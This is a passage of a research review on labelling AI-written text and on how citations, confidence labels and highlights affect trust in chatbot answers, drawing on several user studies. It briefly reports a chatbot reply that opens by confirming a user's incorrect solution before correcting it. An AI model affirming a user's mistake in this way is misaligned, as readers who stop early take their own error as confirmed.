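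Logs of this kind also let researchers follow AI text through a draft. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, replayed 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with short suggestions from GPT-3. Writers kept 92.8 percent of the AI's characters and 90.4 percent of their own. In a second data set, programmers accepted code suggestions but later discarded 62.2 percent of them, kept about a quarter in part, and left only 13.7 percent intact.

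Davalos and Zhang also tested whether timing alone could replace the labels. Their classifier caught almost every simulated case of pasting in a finished AI text and editing it lightly. But it could barely tell ordinary collaboration from writing with little or no AI help. Its F1 score for collaborative writing sessions was 0.94, only slightly better than the 0.93 it would have scored by calling every real session collaborative. Software therefore has to record the source of text when the text arrives, because it cannot reliably identify the source later.

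### HaLLMark

HaLLMark is a research prototype that Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues (2024) built for creative writers. It shows, side by side, a text editor, a chat panel for GPT-4 and a history of the writer's prompts. When the writer copies words from a GPT-4 reply into the story, those words turn orange. If the writer changes some of them, the changed part loses its colour and counts as the writer's own.

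Green marks text that the AI influenced, such as a passage the writer has completely reworded, and only the writer can apply it. Hoque and colleagues tried to find such passages automatically, by measuring their similarity to GPT-4's replies and by using OpenAI's detector for AI text, but judged both methods too unreliable.

A timeline shows a grey block for each new line of writing and a blue or purple block for each prompt, depending on whether the writer asked for new text or for edits. Pointing at a prompt's block shows the prompt and highlights any text that came from it. A pie chart shows how much of the story the AI wrote or influenced. Writers can change any label, because the tool is meant to help them follow publishers' rules on AI rather than enforce them.

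Thirteen published writers each spent 20 minutes writing a story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes writing another in an ordinary editor with a GPT-4 chat panel. The order of the two sessions varied between writers. The table gives averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals for two of the measures.

| Measure | Ordinary editor | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story copied unchanged from GPT-4 | 13.7% (6.3–19.8) | 3.5% (1.2–5.3) |
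| Prompts asking for new text | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Comfort with publishing under their own name (1–7) | 3.4 (2.0–4.8) | 4.9 (4.2–5.7) |
| Usefulness for telling others about AI use (1–7) | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Usefulness for following AI rules (1–7) | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The study measured ownership with the question about publishing. The improvement was medium-sized, but the intervals overlap and the sample is small. The evidence on control comes from interviews, in which one writer described a feeling of "reassurance and control" that the ordinary editor had not provided. Ratings of pride in the story and of its uniqueness hardly differed.

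Writers asked GPT-4 for new text about as often in both editors but left much less of it unchanged in HaLLMark. One said that seeing the highlights and the pie chart encouraged them to modify the AI's text. Rewording that text removes its orange marking, so the drop from 13.7 to 3.5 percent doesn't prove that the AI contributed less to the plot or the ideas. The writers also read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing beforehand, which may have made them more careful than usual.

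Some writers were uneasy about the marks. Two thought the tool could make people nervous about overusing AI, and another would share the timeline with readers but not the percentages, fearing they would reduce the work to a number. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a stronger reaction in *Plotania*, where visible attribution made writers more aware of the AI's contributions but also made them anxious about their identity and led them to use the AI less.

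### Grammarly Authorship and iA Writer

Grammarly brought this kind of logging to programs that students already use. According to Grammarly's *Authorship* page, the tool works in Google Docs, Microsoft Word and the teaching platform Canvas. Grammarly (2024) explains that the tool needs access to the browser's clipboard to distinguish text copied from ChatGPT or Claude from text copied from Wikipedia. If it cannot identify the source, for instance because the user copied from a private browsing window, it labels the text as from an unknown source.

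The writer switches Grammarly's tool on for a document and can later generate a report with statistics, the full text in colours that show its sources, and a replay of the writing process. Nobody else sees the report unless the writer shares it. Grammarly stresses that the tool records how text entered the document, unlike AI detectors, which guess from its style. This makes false accusations less likely, but a student who reads an AI answer on a phone and retypes it will still appear to have written it.

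*Humanly* (2026) describes a writing platform with its own AI assistant. The platform can package a session's logs and replay into a sealed certificate for a teacher or reviewer. This lets the writer take the record outside the platform, but the log still covers only AI help given inside it.

iA Writer relies on the user's honesty. iA's *Authorship* support page explains that users declare the author themselves, for example with a "paste as" command. When a user pastes a whole ChatGPT conversation, the app recognises the words "You" and "ChatGPT" before the turns and offers to label them. AI text was originally grey and turned black as the user typed over it. iA's *See what AI wrote* describes a redesign that replaced the grey with rainbow colours, because users could too easily overlook it.

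### Sentences with two authors

These records become less clear when a person and an AI have both worked on a sentence. Suppose someone planning the Harnwick trip types "museum closed tues so lets go weds" and has an AI tidy it into "The museum is closed on Tuesday, so let's go on Wednesday." All of the content is the user's, but much of the wording is new. The three tools would treat the result differently:

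| Tool | Label on the tidied sentence |
|---|---|
| HaLLMark, after the user pastes in GPT-4's version | Written by AI |
| Grammarly Authorship until late 2025, with Grammarly's own rewriting tool | Typed by a human |
| iA Writer, with its command for pasting edits | AI for the changes, the user for the rest |

*How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) criticized Grammarly's label for text rewritten by its "Humanizer". Grammarly showed this text in green as "Typed by a Human", with a smaller note below saying that its AI had rephrased the text. The log had evidently recorded the rewrite correctly, but the display obscured it. *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that the company has since changed the label.

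In the opposite case, a person rewrites an AI paragraph word by word. HaLLMark and iA Writer gradually reassign the paragraph to the person, even if its argument and structure are still the AI's, because a log of characters records wording, not where an idea came from. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) suggests replacing the single "AI-generated" label with separate descriptions of what happened to the wording, how the text was produced and how someone reviewed it. These would describe the tidied sentence well, but they are too long to show beside every sentence.

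Some tools drop the distinction on purpose. In the prototype described in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), AI suggestions are grey until the writer accepts them, and then they look like the rest of the draft. The log still contains their source, but readers of the finished document can't see it.

### Showing the AI's share to readers

A reader who gets such a record may still misjudge it. In *More Human or More AI?*, Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026) showed 32 people two news articles, each in a version written mostly by a journalist and one written mostly by ChatGPT. An explanation below each article described who had done what, in one of four forms: a short text, a timeline with icons of a person and a robot, a timeline of editorial tasks, or a small chatbot with set questions.

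Readers usually recognised which kind of article they were reading, but the design affected their answers. With the person-and-robot timeline, readers' odds of assigning a larger role to the AI in a mostly human-written article were about 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other designs. This may be because a timeline can give a small task, such as writing a headline, as much space as writing the article. The task timeline seemed to have the opposite effect on mostly AI-written articles, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure.

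*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) shows a text's writing history within the text itself, using marks that imitate traces of work on paper, such as eraser crumbs. These marks give readers a sense of where the effort went, but they don't show whether the statements are true.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that readers need the latter more. They tested an interface that shows the density of verified claims in a text. Among their 81 participants, those who saw it distinguished true texts from fabricated ones by a very wide margin (1.82 standard deviations), while those who saw no signal showed no detectable ability to tell them apart. The interface was idealised, so a product that had to verify claims automatically would probably help less.

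### The user's claims in a chatbot's answer

A log of who wrote each character doesn't help inside a chatbot's answer, because the model writes all of it, including the parts that repeat what the user said. If the user writes that the museum is free on Wednesdays and the chatbot replies, "Since admission is free on Wednesdays, that is the best day", the user's belief looks like something the chatbot found.

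OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, includes a real example in which a user shares a solution to the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1 and asks whether it looks okay. The new model's reply begins by confirming that the solution is correct. Further down, it substitutes the user's answer, x = 3, and finds that √10 does not equal 2. It then identifies the mistake, which the user made when moving all the terms to one side, and solves the equation correctly. A user who read only the first lines would have taken their own wrong answer as the chatbot's conclusion.

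The interface already has the user's message, so it could search the answer for statements that resemble it and label them "you said this". As with retrieved pages, a resemblance wouldn't prove that the message caused the statement. Proving that would take an ablation like ContextCite's. But a resemblance is often enough to justify warning the reader that the statement may not be independent confirmation.

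### Memories and files

The user's words can also come from a conversation months earlier. Chatbots with a memory feature save notes about the user and add them to the context of later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT users who donated their data. Only 4 percent followed an explicit request to remember something, judging by words such as "remember" or "save" in the user's message. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar result for 1,057 users in four Global South countries.

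Dash and colleagues found that 84 percent of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said. An answer based on one of the remaining notes could attribute to the user something they never said. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), an interview study, one user complained that the system announces when it updates memories but "won't tell you which memory was used".

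The main chatbots now show some of this:

| Product | What the user can see | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A list of past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails below the answer | The list may be incomplete |
| Gemini | References to personal sources, or an explanation in the answer | Gemini may leave them out |
| Google's AI Mode | Icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search beside the text | An icon names an app, so the user has to tap it to see the item |
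| Claude | A visible search of past chats, with links to the originals | Anthropic describes no such links for saved memories |

ChatGPT began listing the past chats it used as sources in January 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. In May, OpenAI extended the list to saved memories and other personal context, but cautioned that it may show only some of the most relevant chats. The list applies to the answer as a whole. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT recommends tea shops to a user who "already hit Asha Tea House pretty often", and nothing in the text separates this remembered habit from the facts about the shops. The list disappears when the user shares the chat through a link, which protects their privacy but means the recipient can't see what shaped the personalised answer.

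Google's AI Mode comes closest to marking individual spans. PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads* describes icons beside the text that draws on each app, and users can tap an icon to reach the email or photo. For Gemini, Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says only that the chatbot "will try to reference or explain" what it used, and suggests that users ask when it doesn't. The chatbot's answer would be another source report, with the same weaknesses.

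Memory can also affect an answer indirectly. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the chatbot may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to write a web search. If it remembers that the user is vegetarian, a search for cafés near the museum may return only vegetarian ones. A link to a café's page would then be an accurate citation, but it would not explain why ChatGPT left out other cafés nearby.

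In both ChatGPT and Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The interface can then still display the memory but can no longer link to the original text.

Gemini users can test how their personal data affects an answer by choosing "Try without personalization", which generates the answer again without past chats, saved instructions or connected apps. The test is crude because it removes all the personal sources at once, and two answers to the same question can differ by chance. But if the café recommendations change completely, the user has good reason to suspect that something Gemini had stored about them influenced the first answer.

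## Survey experiments on links, source labels and trust

A link beside the statement that the Harnwick museum closes on Tuesdays may make a reader believe it more, even if the reader never opens the link. This added trust is good only if the statement is correct. If the model has misread the page, the link makes the mistake more convincing.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. So even trust in a correct answer can be unwarranted, if the reader would have believed a false one just as readily. Researchers can test for this by worsening only the answer or its sources and checking whether trust falls. They have done so by breaking links, attaching random citations and putting identical labels on right and wrong answers.

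### Links and colours on Google's AI Overviews

The largest test of links is *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025). In January 2024, Li and Aral entered nine queries into Google and saved the AI-written summaries. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The others were about inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the harm from climate change. That spring, 4,927 US adults from the online panel Prolific read all nine summaries in random order. The sample resembled the US population in gender and ethnicity but had too few people over 65.

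The text of each answer was the same for everyone, but six groups of about 800 people saw it presented differently. One group saw the plain text. The others saw it with source links, with coloured highlighting, with a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, after an explanation of how AI search works, or as an ordinary Google result that supposedly involved no AI. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of these five ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also said whether they would share the answer with an interested friend.

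| Comparison | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links, compared with a plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One invalid link, compared with valid links only | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Highlighting, compared with a plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Orange only, compared with green and orange | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Few users found it helpful, compared with many | −0.21 | −0.29 |
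| Explanation, compared with a plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Ordinary search result, compared with a plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |

The effect of links is small, at about 0.07 standard deviations. It is also less certain than it appears in the main analysis, which treats each person's nine ratings as independent. In a stricter check, Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments 500 times to see how often chance alone produced an effect as large. The p-value for links rose from below 0.001 to 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing. The effect of highlighting held up well. The finding that people trust AI answers less than ordinary search results did not hold up (p = 0.27), although people were still less willing to share AI answers.

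Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that AI Overviews spread from 7 to 229 countries between 2024 and 2025, so even a small effect may matter.

To test invalid links, Li and Aral replaced one link in an answer with a broken address or, for two of the questions, with a working link to an irrelevant page. This barely changed trust, although the margin of error includes a fall of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links had added. The answer's other links remained valid, so the experiment does not show how people would react if every source were invented.

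Two of Google's answers already contained mistakes and needed no tampering. The answer on fighting inflation included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer too, although readers could have discovered the mistake by opening one of them.

In Li and Aral's experiment, links significantly affected trust for only three of the nine questions: inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of the police. In a smaller study, *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people the same pair of answers before and after adding supporting passages. The passages raised trust on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored them on subjective ones. Li and Aral's results don't fit this pattern well, since links significantly affected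 trust on police oversight, a matter of debate, but not on how often adults need vaccines.

### What the highlighting meant

Li and Aral placed the colours by hand, with green on statements that had valid references and orange on claims that were disputed online. They gave participants the same explanation that Google used for Gemini's coloured check, so the colours stood for support on the web, although Li and Aral describe them as showing the AI's confidence.

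Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether confidence is high or low, but no group saw green alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of green from that of orange. Everyone in the highlighting group saw some answers with both colours and some with only orange. If they saw the two versions about equally often, the figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the two colours together hardly changed it, although Li and Aral report that both versions lowered trust.

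Orange highlights marked disputed claims, so participants may have been right to report lower trust after seeing them. But they rated each answer as a whole, so their scores do not show whether they doubted only the orange sentences or the rest of the answer too.

### Clicks and time

Participants with links spent 5.9 seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks than those with plain AI answers. Those with highlighting spent 5.1 seconds less and made 0.41 fewer clicks than the plain group. Clicks are a poor measure of interest in the sources because the count includes those needed to fill in the six ratings. Differences of this size can evidently arise for reasons other than source links, since the four other groups also made 0.41 to 0.57 fewer clicks than the plain group and none of these five groups had links in its answers.

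Li and Aral also found that people with more trust in an AI answer clicked more and spent less time on it, and they suggest that these people may have been less critical. But each extra point of trust was associated with only 0.11 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds. Trust explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in either measure, so it is almost no help in predicting how carefully a given person read an answer.

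### Random citations in a live chatbot

People may judge answers differently when they have asked the questions themselves. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 Prolific users each asked ten questions of their own on a website that ran ChatGPT with GPT-4. The site cut long answers to three sentences and showed each answer with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

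The citations came from a Google search for pages relevant to the finished answer, so none of them could be faithful. Some participants instead received random citations taken from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over it.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations lowered it by 0.27.

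Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that citations raise trust in general. Added together, their two estimates put answers with random citations only 0.13 points above answers with none, which is within the margin of error. The only direct comparison they report is for answers whose random citations the reader had checked, which averaged 7.55, slightly below answers without citations. Like Li and Aral's main analysis, their calculations treat ratings from the same person as independent, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

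The lower rating for random citations is also puzzling. Participants had to point at a citation to find out that it was irrelevant, and they pointed at citations in only about one cited answer in ten. The ratings of those few answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27 points, but checked answers with random citations scored only about half a point below the average for all cited answers. Much of the difference may therefore come from who happened to be in each group and what they asked.

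### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants pointed at a citation in 193 of the 1,976 cited answers, and gave lower trust ratings when they did. Ding and colleagues follow the philosopher Annette Baier in treating trust as a willingness not to monitor someone, so their theory predicts that people who doubt an answer will be more likely to check it. Their statistical model also uses trust to predict checking. The abstract, however, reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which sounds as if checking lowered trust.

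The data do not show whether checking a source lowered trust or distrust led people to check. People rated each answer after any check, so an irrelevant address could have lowered the rating. They could also have doubted the answer first and then looked for a source, or a difficult question could have made them both less trusting and more curious. Ratings did not fall on the answers that followed a check, even when the citation was random, so checking does not seem to have damaged trust in the chatbot as a whole. To measure how checking affects trust in a single answer, researchers would have to randomly choose who sees the source, for instance by showing the full address to half of the participants.

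Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found some support for the idea that distrust leads to checking. They gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. A browser extension recorded which pages the participants opened. People's general attitudes to chatbots predicted checking better than the properties of the answer did. Some people checked regardless of what the chatbot told them, and others never checked. However, participants answered the questions about trust after the task, so what they found while checking may have influenced their replies.

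The same recordings suggest that tracking mouse movements over citations misses a lot of checking. Excluding AI tools, only 1 percent of the pages people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to, so most people who checked an answer evidently did their own search. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found low use of links. ChatGPT had the highest rates of the chatbots tested, at about 22 percent for hovering over references and 12 percent for clicking on them. Satisfaction remained high for almost all the chatbots.

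### Conflicting readings of "confidence"

A label such as "high confidence" asks less of the reader than a link, because there is nothing to open. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, began by asking eight Americans aged 16 to 29 what such a label would mean to them. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what that meant. Applied to the museum answer, their readings of "85% confident" would be:

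| Reading | What it would mean for the museum answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of being right | The answer has an 85 percent chance of being right |
| Share that is right | About 85 percent of what the answer contains is right |
| Share based on the source | About 85 percent of the answer comes from the museum's page |
| Checking already done | The chatbot has verified the answer, so the user need not |

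Several people switched between readings of the confidence label during the interview. One reading matches what researchers usually mean by confidence. Another takes the label to describe the answer's origin, which could lead someone to conclude that an answer is reliable because it closely follows an outdated page. The most dangerous reading is that the answer has already been checked, because people then treat an estimate as a reason not to check it themselves. One participant said that a very confident answer meant "you double-checked, you verified".

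Most of the eight participants preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact, although some found a number vague unless the chatbot explained how it arrived at it. They also wanted to see sources, ideally with the relevant passage quoted, but admitted that they might not open a link when in a hurry.

Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots at least monthly. Respondents said they check answers mostly by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot about its confidence was among the least common methods. Seventy-nine percent thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, compared with 59 percent for everyday matters such as recipes.

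In the same survey, 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time. This is compatible with the low rates of checking recorded in other studies, because the 95 percent would include someone who checks one answer in twenty. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42 percent of those who received citations checked at least one over ten questions.

### Confidence labels and source labels compared

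In June 2025, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults for their experiment through the polling company YouGov. All of them used AI at least monthly. Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The screenshot showed a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high.

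The answer came with one of five marks, or none:

- a line below it with the words "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same words in a separate speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of sources
- source icons and a sentence in the answer that expressed high or low confidence, such as one claiming that plant experts agree

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

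Before this, the type of mark explained only about 0.3 percent of the variation in trust. Trust was slightly higher with confidence labels and source icons than with percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations, even though most of the people interviewed had preferred percentages. Neither labels nor icons differed significantly from no mark. This is compatible with Li and Aral's finding that links raise trust a little, because only about 1,040 people saw either source icons alone or no mark, too few to detect such a small effect.

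People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence mark rated right answers 3.77 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the wording of the mark influenced them as much as whether the answer was true. The mark had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, which means the trust it produced was unwarranted.

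This result comes partly from the design. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so the marks gave no information about whether it was right. If the two effects add up, a perfectly accurate mark would double the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 to 0.30 points, which is still small on a five-point scale.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the effect of the marks disappeared. Their trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. A mark can add little once people know the truth, so this result doesn't show that marks are useless in ordinary use, where nobody reveals the correct answer. People without such feedback can go on believing a bad assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that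 an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded participants 48 percent of the time.

Trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence marks and by 0.41 points after low-confidence ones, averaged over right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should therefore be cautious about expressing confidence. But people rated answers with high-confidence marks as more accurate to begin with, so their trust may have fallen more simply because it started higher.

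Four of the paper's six authors list Meta as an affiliation, and one of the four also lists OpenAI. Both companies run chatbots and have an interest in whether such marks are worth adding. The European Union and the Pioneer Centre for AI funded the research. The paper recommends building source information into the interface, although a company could use the small effects as an argument against marks. Business ties are common in this field. Accenture helped fund Li and Aral's study, and three of Ding's co-authors worked at Deloitte.

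### Stated trust and fixed screenshots

Screenshots are good for comparing first impressions. A live chatbot's answers vary, but researchers control every word in a screenshot, so they can be fairly sure that a difference between two large groups comes from the mark. However, participants could not open the source icons in Warren and colleagues' screenshots, so the experiment tested whether sources make an answer look better, not whether they help people find mistakes. Participants were also not going to use the answers to water a plant or take medicine, and Warren and colleagues acknowledge that people may have had little reason to pay attention to the marks.

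Participants in Li and Aral's experiment could open the links, but they had not asked the questions themselves and were paid the same whether or not they checked the answers. They probably checked less than someone about to take a train to Harnwick, who has a better reason to open the museum's page.

Ratings of trust are also hard to compare with a system's accuracy. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that many studies ask only for overall trust, but calibration depends on how that trust compares with what the system can do. If a reader gives the museum answer five out of seven, researchers can't tell whether that is too high, because the rating doesn't correspond to a specific chance that the answer is right. Researchers can instead compare ratings of right and wrong answers, as Warren and colleagues did, or ask people how likely an answer is to be right. Li and Aral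 did neither, nor did Ding and colleagues.

Other experiments record people's decisions, because a survey of trust alone may not show how much people rely on AI. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who said they had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly for social reasons.

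## Experiments on decisions: coloured highlights, sources and checking

Researchers can measure reliance directly by giving people a choice with a right answer and an AI tool that is sometimes wrong, then recording what they choose. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asking participants to imagine running a delivery service and choose between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space relative to its length, so a full comparison required four measurements and two divisions.

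In the first of two experiments, 90 people chose between pairs of cars using either an ordinary web search or a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, both groups chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time, and people with the AI tool took about half as long. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because GPT-3.5 tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats upright, when the task called for the figure with them folded. On that pair, 93 percent of the web searchers chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those with the AI tool.

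Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 made a single search for the fifth pair, and 23 of those 30 received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who made four or more searches all received correct figures and chose the right car. Nobody who received a wrong answer checked it. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable, so people apparently hadn't noticed the mistake.

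### Red and green figures

The second experiment tested whether coloured highlights would make people check the AI's answers. All 120 participants used an AI tool, this time built on the older GPT-3, to compare three pairs of cars, and the third pair was again the hard one. One group saw plain text, another saw each measurement highlighted in red or green, and a third saw only the red highlights. The software made a measurement green if GPT-3 had given its token a probability above 50 percent, and red otherwise. For "47.2", it used only the probability of "47".

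| Measure | No colour | Red and green | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice on the hard pair | 26% | 58% | 53% |
| Rated reliability of results (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Rated search experience (1–5) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

Both coloured versions at least doubled accuracy. With about 40 people in each group, the difference between the two versions is too small to draw much from. None of the differences in ratings was significant, so a questionnaire about trust would have shown almost none of the effect.

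The gain came from further searches. The tool's answer was right in the second task and wrong in the third. In the group with plain text, 19 people began by asking for the full comparison, and only two of them made a meaningful follow-up search in either task. In the two groups with colour, 5 of the 24 people who began this way followed up in the second task, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Colour therefore led people to check mainly when there was a mistake to find, which an identical warning under every answer could not do. Even so, about half of the 31 did not search again.

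To create a mistake that another search could correct, the researchers gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every search except the first one in the third task. That search often returned wrong figures in red, and a later one would usually return the right figures. Someone who asks a real chatbot the same question again may get the same mistake, though narrower questions might work better. In the first experiment, GPT-3.5 was not given the measurements, but it still gave correct figures to everyone who made four or more searches.

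Colours based on token probability may also be less accurate in practice. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that a token's probability does not necessarily match its chance of being right, and that training a model on human preferences can make the mismatch worse. They used GPT-3 because OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5. GPT-3 was already dated when they ran the experiments in 2023, and a chatbot in late 2026 could look up the dimensions online.

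Better models create a further difficulty, because a warning colour is less informative when mistakes are rare. In the experiment, one task in three was likely to contain a mistake. Suppose instead that one figure in fifty is wrong, and that the software colours 80 percent of the wrong figures red but also 5 percent of the right ones. The share of red figures that are actually wrong is then

(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.25

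Three out of four red figures would be correct, and users might soon stop checking them.

### Explanations and sources

The car-search tool had no links, and people who saw the colours were more likely than the others to complain about the lack of sources. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. The middle columns of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and the last column shows how often they were right overall.

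| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right answers by six. The rise was not significant by itself, but the effect of sources clearly differed between right and wrong answers. When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

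Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how accurate the AI is. The explanation gains 6.5 points when the AI is right and costs 8.7 when it is wrong. If a is the share of questions the AI gets right, the explanation improves people's overall accuracy when

6.5a > 8.7(1 − a)

or when a is above about 0.57. A good chatbot exceeds that on most everyday questions. If people reacted to it as they did to Theta, they would do best overall with both, but they would accept more of its remaining mistakes than with links alone.

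Sources helped even though most people never opened one. Of the 308 participants, 189 opened no sources, and 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37 percent of the time if they had opened a source, 24 percent if they had links but didn't open them, and about 20 percent if they had no links. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect who clicked. Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time.

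The links in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took the answers from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, which supplied real and mostly accurate pages, so wrong answers came with pages that could contradict them. The links were not faithful citations, because ChatGPT had not used them, but they still helped people find mistakes. In a commercial chatbot, a mistake may come from the cited page itself, and opening that page would then confirm it.

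When Theta gave a wrong answer on its own, people rated their confidence in their own final answer at 4.9 out of 7. With links, this rose to 5.4, and fewer people wanted to ask a follow-up question. Links thus reduced the number of people who accepted a wrong answer but may have made those who still accepted it more certain.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70 percent of the time) than when it did not (83 percent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions without any information about where the text came from.

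### Claim-by-claim evidence in PaperTrail

More detailed evidence can lower trust without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for asking an AI about scientific papers. A language model splits each paper into claims in advance, then splits each answer the same way and matches the two sets. When the user clicks on a claim in the answer, the interface shows the matching claim from the paper and its evidence. Claims from the papers appear in teal if the answer includes them and in red if it leaves them out.

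Twenty-six researchers at NASA, the US space agency, edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. Average trust in the AI was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared each draft with the edited version after removing common words such as "the":

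reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means the person changed nothing. The averages were 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant.

Lack of time probably contributed to this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the simpler interface, and one complained that it was too cluttered for a small laptop screen.

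The experiment could easily have missed a real change in reliance. With 26 people, a comparison of this kind has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is nearly 0.6 standard deviations or larger. The formula also counts edits whether or not they correct anything. Someone who found and deleted the one false claim in a draft would score close to 1, while someone who reworded every sentence but kept the false claim would score much lower. A better test would be to plant known errors in the drafts and count how many remained after editing.

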